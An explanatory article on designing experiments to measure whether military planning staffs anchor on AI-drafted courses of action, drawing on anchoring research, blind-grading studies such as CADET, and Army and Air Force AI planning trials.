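# How to measure whether military staffs anchor on AI-drafted plans

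## Anchoring on a draft plan, and why it is hard to see

Anchoring is people's tendency to keep their judgements close to the first number or proposal they see. Psychologists showed it with simple numerical questions, but it could also affect any work that starts from someone else's draft. A military staff, the group of officers who prepare a plan for a commander, can now ask a language model for a first draft and edit it. If the final plan resembles the draft, the draft may have been good, or it may have narrowed what the officers considered. The finished plan would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires an experiment.

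Suppose a brigade has orders to seize the far bank of a river within two days. A language model reads the orders and writes a course of action, which is one possible way to carry out the mission. Under this draft, the brigade would cross at the northern of two fords with most of its force, feint at the southern one, and keep a tank company in reserve behind a hill. The staff works on the draft for ten hours, correcting the timings, moving the artillery and rewriting the supply plan. In the version the commander approves, the brigade still crosses in the north and feints in the south, and the reserve is still behind the same hill. The approved plan does not show whether the officers looked hard at the southern ford and rejected it or never considered it.

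That case is invented. In the closest published account, a brigade staff of the 101st Airborne Division on a training rotation in Louisiana had AI draft its operations orders but built its courses of action by hand at the map, as three of its officers recount for the Modern War Institute. Their commander, Col. Ryan Bell, thinks language models are poor at that step because they "don't really understand three-dimensional space", according to Breaking Defense (2026). Others have gone further. *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (Denzel, 2026) describes the use of language models in live campaign planning at U.S. Forces Japan. The Army Research Laboratory has taken COA-GPT, which writes courses of action itself, to an experiment at Fort Irwin, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield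 planning*. Access is also wide, since the Pentagon opened a military version of ChatGPT for controlled unclassified work in August, as *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) reports.

### What a staff does and what it produces

U.S. Army staffs plan in a fixed sequence, which the Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) divides into seven steps: the staff receives the mission, analyses it, develops courses of action, analyses those, compares them, obtains the commander's approval for one, and writes the order. A newer Army manual, *Planning and Orders Production* (2022), has replaced some of the doctrine behind the guide, but the 101st Airborne officers still describe a seven-step process.

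During mission analysis, the staff works out what the higher headquarters has asked for, what further tasks that implies, and what the enemy and the ground permit. It also sets the criteria for comparing options later, because choosing them early removes one source of bias. The staff then develops courses of action by picking the operation that will directly accomplish the mission, adding the operations that make it possible, and assigning units to each. Each candidate must be feasible with the available resources, acceptable in expected losses and risk, suitable to the problem, complete, and distinguishable, meaning significantly different from the other candidates. The last requirement matters most here, because a staff that has really considered only one idea will struggle to meet it honestly.

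The staff next wargames the candidates. Officers gather around a map and talk through each one in turns, each with a friendly action, an enemy reaction and a friendly counteraction. If this exposes weak points, the staff fixes them or drops the candidate. The commander can then choose one candidate or combine parts of several into a new one.

Staffs record a course of action in three products as it moves through these steps. The sketch is drawn on a map and shows unit boundaries, known enemy positions, the lines along which forces advance, the objectives and the main effort. The statement puts the same idea into words and gives each subordinate unit a task and a purpose. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) includes this fragment of one: "Task Force Arrow attacks along axis Bull." The synchronization matrix is a grid with time periods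 across the top and units or functions (artillery, supply, intelligence, the enemy) down the side, and each cell shows what one unit or function does in one period.

An earlier planning tool, CADET, built by Kott and colleagues, took a human sketch and statement and expanded them in about 20 seconds into a plan of up to 500 detailed actions, which the planner then edited. The idea still came from the officers. When a language model writes the course of action, the officers may end up refining the details of an idea that none of them had. The model could also influence the staff earlier, during mission analysis, when they are still deciding what the problem is. Students at the Marine Corps' Command and Staff College were more likely to use a language model at that stage than in later steps, according to War on the Rocks.

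### From a wheel of fortune to a whole plan

In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 among those who had seen 10, and 45 among those who had seen 65. Psychologists divide the gap between the estimates by the gap between the anchors to get an anchoring index. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. People can also supply their own anchor. High school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or the same product written in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the first version and 512 for the second, while the right answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied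 the first few numbers and then adjusted too little.

A draft plan may contain a great deal of useful information, whereas the number spun on the wheel carries none about Africa. This matters for measurement because any movement towards the spun number is a mistake, but movement towards a draft may be justified. For example, if the draft takes into account a detail in the orders that the southern ford floods at night, the staff is right to move towards it.

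A plan also has no single scale for measuring how close it is to a draft. An estimate of 45 is closer to 65 than an estimate of 25 is, but a plan consists of many linked choices, and a staff can rewrite nearly all of the text while keeping the central idea. Something similar happens in ordinary writing. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) reports that people revised the AI's first drafts heavily. The first drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another in meaning than the submitted texts were. Yet the submitted texts were still more alike than texts written without AI, even though in one study the difference in shared wording had almost disappeared. These writers were not planners, and similarity among texts is not quite the same as similarity to a draft. Still, the result is a good reason not to judge a plan's independence by the number of edits.

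### Why a plan has no answer key

Unlike the African question, which anyone can look up, the brigade's river crossing has no correct answer, mainly because the enemy can respond. Whether the northern ford is the better one depends on where the enemy puts its reserve, which depends in turn on what the enemy sees the brigade doing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts "What will the enemy do?" among the questions whose uncertainty nobody can fully remove.

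Experience doesn't fill the gap either, because most plans are never carried out. According to Kott and colleagues, staffs usually develop at least three courses of action for a mission, so at least two of every three go unused. Of the plans that a force does carry out, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Planning* says "few ever" run precisely as written.

Suppose the brigade crosses in the north and wins. That single result does not show that the southern crossing would have failed or lost more lives. The brigade may have chosen badly and been lucky with the fog. Ranking the two plans by results would require fighting the same battle many times with each, against an enemy free to respond. Simulations can imitate this, but only by making assumptions about the enemy, and those assumptions are what is in dispute. Denzel makes the same point about whole campaigns, that the judgements that matter most cannot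 be proven correct in advance. Experienced officers can usefully grade plans without knowing who wrote them, but their grades are still opinions.

Some parts of a plan have right answers. The 101st Airborne staff caught its AI tools inverting phase lines (the map lines that mark stages of an advance), inventing names for control measures and getting travel times wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. A map and the original order are enough to prove these errors. Experimenters can use them, but they are the exception, and a plan without them may still be poor.

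### A causal definition

Without an answer key, anchoring has to be defined by the draft's effect on the final plan rather than by whether that plan was wrong. A staff has anchored on a draft if its final plan differs from the plan it would have made after seeing another draft, or none, and if the draft's information and merits do not justify the difference.

A little notation helps. Let P(d) be the plan a staff would finish after seeing draft d, and P(0) the plan the same staff would finish with no draft. Let S be some measure of how closely a plan resembles d, running from 0 to 1. Then the pull of the draft on that staff is

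S(P(d), d) − S(P(0), d).

The second term is the baseline similarity, which is how closely the staff's plan would have resembled the draft if the staff had never seen it. Nobody can compute this difference for a single staff, because only one of the two plans exists. A staff that has planned with the draft cannot plan the same mission again without its influence, because the officers now know the scenario and remember the draft. A new scenario does not help much, since it poses a different problem with a different baseline.

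Random assignment gets around this. If chance decides which staffs see the draft, the two groups differ on average only in what they saw, so plans by the staffs without it can stand in for the missing plans. For example, if plans by staffs that saw the draft score 0.70 on average for resemblance to it, and plans by the others score 0.50 (both numbers are made up), the average pull is 0.20. Letting staffs choose whether to see a draft would spoil the comparison, because those who ask for one may be short of time or fond of new tools and might have planned differently anyway. Even a good experiment measures only an average over staffs, so a commander cannot use it to determine whether one particular brigade anchored last week.

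Pull is broader than anchoring, because the draft's merits may justify some of that 0.20. To isolate the unjustified part, experimenters can write two drafts that differ only in an arbitrary feature and randomly assign one to each staff. For example, one draft could send the main force over the northern ford and the other over the southern, in a scenario built so that the crossings are equally good. If 75% of the staffs with the northern draft finally cross in the north, against 35% of those with the southern draft, the choice of draft changed the share crossing there by 40 percentage points, and the merits of the fords cannot explain the difference. Similarly, the medians of 25 and 45 in the wheel of fortune experiment show that the wheel affected the estimates, whatever the true share of African countries.

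### Other reasons for a close match

A final plan may resemble the AI draft because both follow the same doctrine. Officers and language models learn planning from the same manuals. Breaking Defense reports that Bell's brigade trained its models on joint, Army and division doctrine, and the U.S. Army's guide gives planners numerical starting points, such as a three-to-one advantage for a deliberate attack. Two planners working independently might therefore both cross in the north with the same force. An evaluator can measure how much resemblance doctrine and terrain produce on their own by having some staffs plan without a draft. An evaluator who has only the draft and the final plan cannot rule out shared doctrine as the explanation.

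Informed adoption is harder to distinguish from anchoring. The staff examined part of the draft, judged it good and kept it, which is what a commander would want. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) contrasts anchoring with a reflective attitude, in which a person considers alternatives to the AI's suggestion and substantively reworks it. That contrast is sensible for creative writing but only half right for a staff, because officers who weigh three alternatives and then keep the draft unchanged have reflected without reworking anything. The amount of rework is therefore a poor guide to whether adoption was informed, and the alternatives that the staff seriously considered are a better one. Experimenters can rule out merit as an explanation by giving staffs drafts that differ only in arbitrary features. They can also plant flaws in a draft, since a staff that had examined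 the flawed part properly would have had grounds to remove it.

A staff may also keep the draft's choice to save effort. By the guide's planning factors, a moderately trained staff needs 30 to 45 minutes to set up a wargame, the same again for the first turn, and 30 minutes for each further turn. Wargaming three courses of action at four turns each therefore takes between seven and a half and nine hours. The 101st Airborne staff produced each of its orders in roughly 23 hours. With so little time, a staff may see that the southern ford is just as good but keep the northern one because the matrix is already filled in. This is a reasonable decision about time, and the two-ford comparison alone cannot distinguish it from anchoring, because keeping the draft's choice does no harm if the fords are equal. Planted flaws help if they are easy to correct and would do serious harm if left in. Experimenters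 can also vary the planning time at random, although extra hours might weaken anchoring as well as the need to save effort. A cleaner test would give every staff both versions, fully worked out, an hour apart and in random order. Switching would then take almost no work, so a lasting preference for whichever version came first would be hard to explain by workload. This last design is proposed here and is not an established method.

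Trust in the source is the remaining rival explanation. A staff may keep a feature without examining it because they believe the author is usually right. CSET warns of automation bias, the habit of over-relying on a machine's output, and notes that language models can increase people's acceptance of erroneous recommendations. Denzel has watched staffs treat a coherent recommendation from the machine as if it were a decision, though nobody had made one yet. The 101st Airborne section chiefs did the opposite and treated none of the machine's output as validated. To test for trust, experimenters can give staffs the same draft under randomly assigned labels, crediting it either to an AI system or to officers in another brigade. If the draft's features survive more often under the AI label, trust in the machine is part of the explanation. Equal survival would not rule out trust, because officers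 may defer to any finished-looking document that reaches them through official channels. A third label, crediting the plan to a cadet who wrote it as an exercise, would show how much of the draft survives when its author has no authority, provided the staff believes the label.

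## Grading plans blind when there is no right answer

Knowing who wrote a plan can influence the officers who grade it as well as those who use it. Evaluators therefore usually give finished plans to experienced officers without saying who or what produced them, and use the grades in place of an answer key. The grades can show whether experts think plans made with AI help are worse than plans made without it. An evaluator needs to know how small a difference the grades could reveal, and what they could not reveal at all.

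### The CADET experiment

Kott and colleagues used blind grading to test CADET, the tool that expands a commander's sketch and statement into a synchronization matrix. They took five brigade-sized attacks from past Army exercises, along with the matrices that the exercise staffs had written by hand. People familiar with such exercises estimated that each matrix had taken about 16 person-hours. CADET then produced its own matrix for each attack in under two minutes. A retired officer spent about 20 minutes editing each one, and changed or deleted at most 2–3% of the entries.

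The experimenters put all the matrices into spreadsheets and made a disguised copy of each without changing its content. They made the copies of human matrices look machine-made by standardising terms and abbreviations and correcting the spelling. They made the copies of CADET matrices look human by adding common spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations. This produced 20 packages, each with a sketch, a statement, a matrix and a questionnaire.

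Nine judges, mostly Army and Marine colonels and lieutenant colonels, each graded four randomly assigned packages without being told how the plans had been made. No judge saw the same scenario twice, so none could directly compare two answers to the same problem. The judges graded each plan from 1 to 10 for correctness and feasibility, and again for completeness and thoroughness. They also compared it with the products they usually saw in the Army. The instructions defined a grade of 5 as typical quality.

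CADET's matrices averaged 4.2 and the human ones 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2. CADET did better in two scenarios, worse in two and equally well in one (Ground, Kott and Budd, 2016, *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations*). Kott and colleagues concluded that the tool made planning dramatically faster without loss of quality.

The disguises may have affected the grades more than the authorship did. Kott and colleagues report the averages for the undisguised matrices, and the averages for the disguised ones follow roughly from the overall figures.

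| Who produced the matrix | Human-looking version | Machine-looking version |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise staff | 3.9 | about 5.0 (inferred) |
| CADET and one editor | about 4.0 (inferred) | 4.4 |

Tidying the human matrices apparently raised their grades by about a point. CADET would have been half a point ahead if graders had seen only undisguised matrices, but among the machine-looking ones the human staffs were ahead by about as much. Each average is based on roughly nine grades, so chance could easily produce gaps of this size. Still, they are larger than the overall gap of 0.2 points between CADET and the staffs, which is a good reason to control how plans look.

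Judges can fail to recognise a machine's work and still mark it down for a feature that comes from the machine. CADET's disguised matrices were still larger and more detailed than usual, and some judges strongly disliked them. Their comments suggest they thought human staff officers had wasted time on needless detail.

### How large a difference nine judges could find

Nine judges with four packages each make 36 readings, or about 18 for each side. With a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

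2 × √(1/18 + 1/18) ≈ 0.67 points.

The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level only if the true difference was at least about 2.8 standard errors, or 1.9 points on a ten-point scale. If CADET's plans had been one point worse, the experiment would probably not have detected it.

The 95% confidence interval also shows that the finding of "no difference" is weak evidence. The human staffs scored 0.2 points higher, but the data are compatible with anything from CADET being 1.5 points worse to its being 1.1 points better. Reliably detecting a one-point difference would take about 63 grades a side, and detecting a half-point difference would take about 250.

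These figures treat every grade as independent, although each judge gave four. There were also only five human plans and five CADET plans, so one unusually weak staff could have shifted the human average no matter how many judges read its matrix.

An evaluator who wants to show that AI drafts do no harm should decide in advance how large a loss would matter, say half a point. The claim is supported only if the confidence interval excludes losses that large or larger. A non-significant difference is not enough, because a small experiment is likely to produce one whether or not the drafts do harm.

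### Setting up the grading

Judges without a common standard may each reward something different. A rubric, or list of what a sound plan must contain, reduces this problem if the evaluator finalises it before anyone reads the plans. Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) built a detailed rubric for *MA-Bench*, which tests language models on the mission analysis step. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises and 1,257 pass/fail requirements for them. In one crisis, U.S. forces must protect Cuban civilians while preparing plans for regime change, and one requirement is that the brief recognise the tension between the two. Each requirement covers a single point that a grader can check in the brief itself, and graders give no credit for style or formatting.

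A list like this helps graders notice what is missing, which is hard to do in a fluent text. About 60% of the requirements the models failed to meet were outright omissions. A rubric for courses of action needs more care because it can easily become an answer key. A criterion such as "The main force crosses at the northern ford" would reward plans for agreeing with the rubric's author, while "The reserve can reach the crossing before the enemy's reserve does" leaves the choice of ford open. In an anchoring experiment, the people who write the rubric should also not have seen the AI draft, or its ideas may end up in the rubric.

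The next step is to remove stylistic traces of AI. A plan based on a language model's draft may keep the draft's tidy headings, uniform phrasing and length. One person can retype every plan into the same template, with the same map symbols and corrected spelling, while an officer checks that the content has not changed. Plans also need a length limit. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues capped briefs at 3,000 words because longer briefs tended to score higher. The rank correlation between length and score was 0.70 without the cap and 0.26 with it. After grading, the evaluator can ask the judges to guess each plan's origin. If they do much better than chance, the origins were not adequately hidden.

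Judges can anchor too, so they should not see the AI draft before they grade. Under the CADET rule, each judge grades only one plan per scenario. This protects against anchoring on an earlier answer but requires many judges when many staffs plan the same mission. Fewer judges can do the work if each grades equal numbers of plans from the draft and no-draft groups, in random order. A harsh judge then lowers both groups' averages by about the same amount.

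Finally, the evaluator should have several judges grade the same plans and report how well they agree. Raw percentages can mislead. Phillips describes a rating scale for tactical thinking, T-BARS, that its developers revised repeatedly with a goal of 80% agreement between raters. On a pass/fail item, two judges who each pass 90% of plans at random will agree 82% of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

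κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means complete agreement. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had four qualified planners grade the same 190 pass/fail items. Their Fleiss's kappa, the version for more than two judges, was 0.42, and they split two against two on 26 items. These experienced planners fell well short of consensus even though the questions were narrow and had written pass conditions. Low agreement isn't inevitable, though, since two graders did agree closely in an experiment on Weasel, another planning aid.

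Some of the disagreement came from unclear wording. For requirements that described a mistake, "pass" meant the brief had made the mistake, and the graders' notes show that this confused them. A trial run with two or three judges and a few spare plans would probably catch such problems.

### How many judges each plan needs

Averaging several judges' grades cancels some of their individual quirks. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average:

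R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the reliability of a single judge, meaning the share of the variation in one judge's grades that reflects differences between plans on which judges agree. Suppose r is 0.4. With six judges per plan, R = (6 × 0.4) / (1 + 5 × 0.4) = 2.4 / 3 = 0.8. The CADET packages had an average of 1.8 judges each.

More judges cannot replace more staffs. Suppose 18 staffs plan with a draft and 18 without, and single grades again have a standard deviation of 2 and a reliability of 0.4. With one judge per plan, the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect is 1.9 points. Six judges would reduce that to 1.3, but even an unlimited number would reduce it only to 1.2, because some staffs plan better than others. Beyond about six judges, the money is better spent on recruiting more staffs.

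Language models could supply extra grades cheaply. The AI judge in *MA-Bench* agreed with the officers on 78% of the items where they had a majority grade, and counting it as a fifth panel member left kappa almost unchanged at 0.41. In an anchoring experiment, however, a model may favour text like its own and so give higher grades to plans that stayed close to an AI draft. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found almost none of this favouritism in three AI judges. But those judges graded briefs written entirely by models, so it would still be sensible to use a judge and a drafting model from different developers.

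Averaging also doesn't remove a preference that all the judges share. If six officers all like detailed plans, their scores will agree, and that agreement will raise the reliability calculated with the Spearman-Brown formula.

### What planners mean by a good plan

Such shared tastes seem to exist. For *What Is a Good Plan?*, Rasmussen, Sieck and Smart interviewed experienced American and British planners and compared five interviews from each country in detail. The Americans wanted a plan to specify how units would carry out their tasks, so that everyone's actions fitted together in time. The British cared more that the reasoning behind the plan was clear, so that subordinates could adapt when things went wrong. The two groups also disagreed about contingencies (prepared responses to possible events), and each considered the other's ideal plan riskier than its own. The Americans thought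 that adding more contingencies reduced risk, while the British thought it increased risk because every contingency brings its own assumptions.

An American panel and a British panel might therefore give the same plan different grades, even if the judges within each panel largely agreed. Ten interviews are too few to establish national styles, and some of the American judges in the CADET experiment also disliked detail. But the finding is reason enough to recruit judges from different backgrounds and to report separate grades for detail, flexibility and clarity of reasoning. The planners from both countries agreed that nobody knows whether a plan is good until it has "made contact".

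Thunholm (2000), in *Ett steg mot en föreskrivande modell för militärt taktiskt beslutsfattande*, a Swedish paper on tactical decision-making, likewise found no agreement on what makes a tactical decision good. He proposed six criteria, which he called a subjective selection:

- how long the decision took
- how clearly it states the goal
- whether it seems credible, feasible and necessary
- how original it is
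- how well it coordinates different weapons and units
- how well it uses experience from earlier wars

A blind judge can assess most of these criteria from the plan itself, but not how long the plan took to make. Originality is also hard to judge, because someone who reads only one plan cannot know whether ten other staffs submitted the same idea. Thunholm includes originality because an enemy can more easily defeat a plan he has foreseen.

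### Feasibility rules, simulations and refereed wargames

Some checks depend less on taste, such as feasibility rules, which test whether a plan is possible. According to Ground and colleagues, staffs working by hand commonly promise support from units that are out of range, commit the same resources twice, or leave resources unused. Planners who wanted drones to watch a target continuously also tended to forget the time needed for refuelling and maintenance. Software or a careful clerk can find such errors without knowing who wrote the plan.

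Legal rules can provide similar checks. For *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of language models' military decisions, three experts in military law turned broad principles into checklists, and a language model applied the checklists to courses of action. Such checks can rule out plans but cannot rank those that pass. For example, the northern and southern crossings may both be lawful and within artillery range.

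A simulation goes further by estimating what would happen. In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) had ten people guard a simulated site with and without advice from a language model. They recorded how participants dealt with each threat and how quickly, and the advice made no measurable difference. The scoring was objective and repeatable, but none of the participants had military experience, and the threats didn't adapt as an enemy commander would have. They appeared at set times and stayed until the right units arrived.

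More elaborate simulations can include enemy manoeuvres. FFI, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, has built a prototype called SWAP for wargaming plans with simulation, and an evaluator could use a similar tool to run every plan against the same enemy courses of action. However, a simulation's assumptions can themselves come from officers. When CADET's developers tried a published method for estimating battle losses, its results did not match what officers expected, so the developers changed the equations and coefficients until the results fitted the officers' experience. A loss estimate from such a model is partly expert opinion, so it is not fully independent evidence about a plan.

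Historical battles have real outcomes instead of simulated ones. *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (2025) compares language models and officers on ten historical battles, with names, dates and places removed, and uses the actual events as the standard. The models failed to identify any of the battles, so they were probably not reciting known outcomes. But as with the river crossing, one recorded outcome doesn't rule out a better plan.

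In a refereed wargame, people play the enemy and an umpire decides what each move achieves. This brings back the thinking opponent but gives the umpire a large influence on the result. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, describes three ways of refereeing. In rigid refereeing, tables and dice settle each move. In free refereeing, the umpire relies on professional judgement. In semi-rigid refereeing, the umpire starts from the rules and can adjust the result.

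Epstein tested how much the choice matters on 378 actions from nine games of a scripted crisis exercise. AI umpires set each action's difficulty, and the die rolls stayed the same. When the same umpire ruled again on the same actions, 3–6% of outcomes changed under semi-rigid refereeing and 14–16% under free refereeing. A panel of four AI umpires reversed 40 of the outcomes produced by the rulebook alone, but the reversals mostly cancelled out, so the total number of successes changed by only 8. Many individual rulings can therefore change while the total barely moves, and a single ruling, such as whether a bridge holds, may decide a battle.

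Human umpires may be more or less consistent than these. An evaluator can find out by having a second umpire rule on a sample of the same moves, with neither umpire knowing which staffs had a draft. That would measure whether the rulings are consistent, not whether they are right, a distinction Epstein stresses. A wargame also tests a plan against one enemy team on one day, so a good plan may lose to an unusually clever opponent.

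### Equal grades are compatible with strong anchoring

Even perfect judges' grades would not show whether staffs anchor on the draft. Suppose 40 staffs plan the river crossing (the numbers are invented). Of the 20 without a draft, 11 cross in the north and 9 in the south. The other 20 receive a draft that crosses in the north, and all 20 cross there. If both crossings are sound, the judges may give each group an average of 6. The draft has still changed what nearly half the staffs in its group would have done, and an enemy who prepares for a northern crossing would now be right every time. The grades don't measure this loss of variety because judges assess each plan separately.

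A difference in grades would not show whether staffs anchored on the draft either. Staffs with the draft might score higher because it was better than their own ideas, whether they examined it or just kept it. They might score lower because checking it took time they needed for the supply plan. Grades can show whether having a draft improved or harmed the plans, which a commander will want to know. But the evaluator has to compare the plans with one another and with the draft to find out how far the draft determined what was in them.

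The CADET grades could not have revealed anchoring on a course of action, even with hundreds of judges. The human staffs and the software worked from the same sketches, which fixed the main idea of each plan before either began.

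## Comparing staffs that plan with and without an AI draft

To learn how a draft affected a staff's plan, an experimenter needs to compare that plan with what similar staffs produce without the draft. Several military trials have come close to this comparison, but their organisers mostly wanted to know whether a tool saved time or produced acceptable plans.

### What military trials have compared

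Around 2000, the U.S. Army's battle laboratory at Fort Leavenworth gave officers CADET and some sketching tools. Among other things, it wanted to find out whether such tools would lead to formulaic plans that an enemy could predict. *AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002) reports that eight majors and lieutenant colonels took part, in two groups of four with roughly equal skills. Kott and colleagues later wrote that each team had eight officers, but the original account is more detailed. After four hours of training, both groups planned the same brigade mission, one by hand and the other with the tools. Each had to produce three courses of action and a synchronization matrix for the best one. The next day the groups swapped roles and planned a second mission of similar difficulty.

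The officers using the tools edited only 10–15% of the entries in the machine's matrix, which Rasch and colleagues took to mean that they agreed with the rest. But they had difficulty understanding the matrix, which was unusually large and detailed, so the light editing may also mean that they didn't examine most of it. Plans made with and without the tools led to similar estimates of losses and duration, and the experimenters saw no sign that the tools made plans less imaginative. Kott and colleagues concluded that the trial had dispelled the concerns.

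The trial by Rasch and colleagues was too small to isolate the effect of the tools. With one team per condition, that effect can't be separated from the difference between the teams. Swapping roles helps, because a stronger group then raises the results for the tools on one day and for manual planning on the other, so its advantage cancels out in the average. But the trial produced only four plans, and an analyst has to estimate four quantities from them: the general level, the difference between groups, the difference between missions and the effect of the tools. That leaves no information about how much plans vary by chance. Rasch and colleagues warn that they had too few runs for statistical conclusions. They add that the groups may have worked better together on the second day, and that one group had to remember its training for longer.

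Even with perfect measurement, the trial could not have shown whether the tools make plans formulaic, meaning that different staffs using them would produce much the same plan. Only one group used the tools on each mission, so there were no two computer-assisted plans for the same mission to compare. Testing this would require several staffs with the tools and several without, all planning the same mission, to see whether the assisted plans were more alike. Also, as in the blind grading of CADET, people, not the software, came up with the main idea of each plan.

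The U.S. Air Force's DASH trials of 2025 mainly compared software's output with people's. In the second, DASH 2, six companies and an Air Force team built tools for choosing which weapon to use against each target. According to Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the tools answered in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as people working alone and were about as accurate. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems within an hour, or about 300 per problem.

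A general involved in the project was more cautious. He told reporters that the tools had produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three, but that some of the machine's options would not have worked. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives his example, a failure to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather. This kind of error matters most when a staff starts from a draft, because officers have to check the details to notice it. They would probably notice a more obvious error, such as an order sending tanks on an air mission, without checking.

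DASH 3 moved on to broader courses of action, such as rerouting aircraft after damage to their home base. The evaluators judged 97% of the best tool's options viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of those people produced. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes and that the tools were up to 90% faster.

The test conditions explain part of the gap. Col. John Ohlund, who led the project, said the organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems and put the operators under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of background, but people forgot or misremembered parts of it, while the winning company had converted all the data into a form its software could use. These details come from Breaking Defense's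 *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The comparison also sets the best of several tools (97%) against the human options as a whole (48%). It would have been fairer to compare the average tool with all the human options, or the best tool with the best human team.

DASH 3 compared the software's drafts with unaided plans, but anchoring concerns the plans people finish after seeing a draft. A tool can plan better than its users and still narrow the options they consider, while a poor tool may have no influence if they ignore it. The final demonstrations in DASH 2 compared the speed, quantity and quality of people's work with and without the tools. The published results don't show how closely the operators kept to the machine's suggestions, which would have been useful to know because one DASH 3 participant described the AI's output as about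 an 80% solution and a good starting point.

Military colleges have tried language models in something closer to ordinary staff work. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a trial at the Army's Command and General Staff College, where 14 students analysed a mission in about five hours with almost no AI help. Two other students built a set of AI agents and produced a parallel briefing in two hours. The organisers scored the AI briefing at 60% "equivalence" to the human one, or 90% if they left out the slides that depended on maps and diagrams. Because 100% meant an exact match, the AI briefing would apparently have earned no credit for a good idea that the human staff had missed.

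This makes equivalence a poor measure of quality but a useful starting point for measuring anchoring, because it gives a rough baseline for how similar the briefings are when the staff hasn't seen the AI's. The comparison also needs a staff that reads the AI briefing before finishing its own. If that staff's briefing matched the AI's at 80%, the estimated pull toward the AI's briefing would be 20 percentage points, though this would be very rough with only one staff on each side.

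Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* describes another trial at the same college, in which a language model refereed a wargame between two sides. The trial compared detailed instructions to the model with simple ones and included no staff working without AI. In one turn, the model left the friendly force at 75% strength, which the students thought too optimistic. The model's output cited strong air and artillery support as the reason. The students reran the turn with weaker support, got figures between 55% and 70%, and decided that the original ruling had been sound. They learned something about how the model reached its result, but also dropped their own judgement in favour of the model's. The rerun was not an independent check because it used the same model.

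A few students at the Marine Corps' Command and Staff College had access to a language model in four planning exercises during 2024–25. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) has data on how often students used it and what they said about it, but does not compare plans made with and without it. Students turned to the model most readily for jobs outside their specialty. An Army artillery officer, for example, was much keener to use it when playing a logistics planner. If this is typical, officers rely on a model most where they are least able to challenge it, so an experimenter should record each officer's specialty. Students who kept using the model in later planning steps thought its answers were better, but those who found it unhelpful had probably stopped using it.

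The most direct report of anchoring comes from a wargame at the Army War College in July 2025. The organisers at first discouraged one team from using its AI system, Donovan. Once they allowed it, the team immediately asked Donovan for a solution and received a plausible plan that did not account for resource limits. The players noticed the problem about thirty minutes into the game, and even then one of them objected, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, conclude that the flawed plan had anchored the team's thinking and delayed the correction.

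That may be right, but Wilcox and Metcalf report no comparison with a team that planned the same game without AI. Such a team might also have overlooked the resource limits, or taken longer than half an hour to notice them. Another exercise they describe shows why a comparison matters. Students used AI to help write policy responses to a Chinese cyber-attack, and neither the students nor the model mentioned Taiwan. The model may not have caused the students' omission, since the lead facilitator said that student proposals had been leaving out Taiwan ever since it faded from the news. The students also ended up with a much less aggressive policy than the model had first recommended, so they had not simply followed it. Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence from both games anecdotal.

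None of these trials measured anchoring. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* advertises a 36% saving in planning time for Thunderforge, the Pentagon planning program the company supplies, but this figure is a vendor's claim about speed and doesn't measure anchoring either.

### Choosing what the other staffs receive

Suppose an experimenter gives some staffs a draft plan for the river crossing that sends the main force over the northern ford. The experimenter could give the other staffs one of several things instead, and the choice determines what the comparison measures.

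| What the comparison staffs receive | What a difference from the draft group reflects |
|---|---|
| The orders and maps only | Everything that having the draft changes |
| The facts in the draft, without a plan | The plan itself, apart from those facts |
| A draft written by officers | Any difference between the AI draft and the human one |
| The same draft under another author's name | Beliefs about who wrote it |
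| The same draft, after they have sketched a plan | Seeing the draft before having an idea of their own |
| The same draft, with more time or a reward for originality | Haste, or a lack of reason to depart from the draft |

Every version of the experiment needs some staffs with no draft, to provide a baseline for how similar plans are. But comparing against these staffs alone can't show why the draft made a difference. The draft may have mentioned, for example, that the southern ford floods at night, which the other staffs missed on page 14 of the orders. A second comparison group can receive every factual statement from the draft, listed by subject, without the plan itself or any recommendations. None of the trials above included such a group.

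In an invented example, 55% of staffs with no draft cross in the north, compared with 65% of those with the fact sheet and 85% of those with the draft. Of the 30-point difference between having the draft and having no draft, 10 points may come from the facts alone and 20 from presenting them as a finished plan. Those 20 points don't isolate anchoring, because a staff may recognise the northern crossing as a good idea that it would not have thought of. To rule out that explanation, the experimenter needs two drafts of equal merit.

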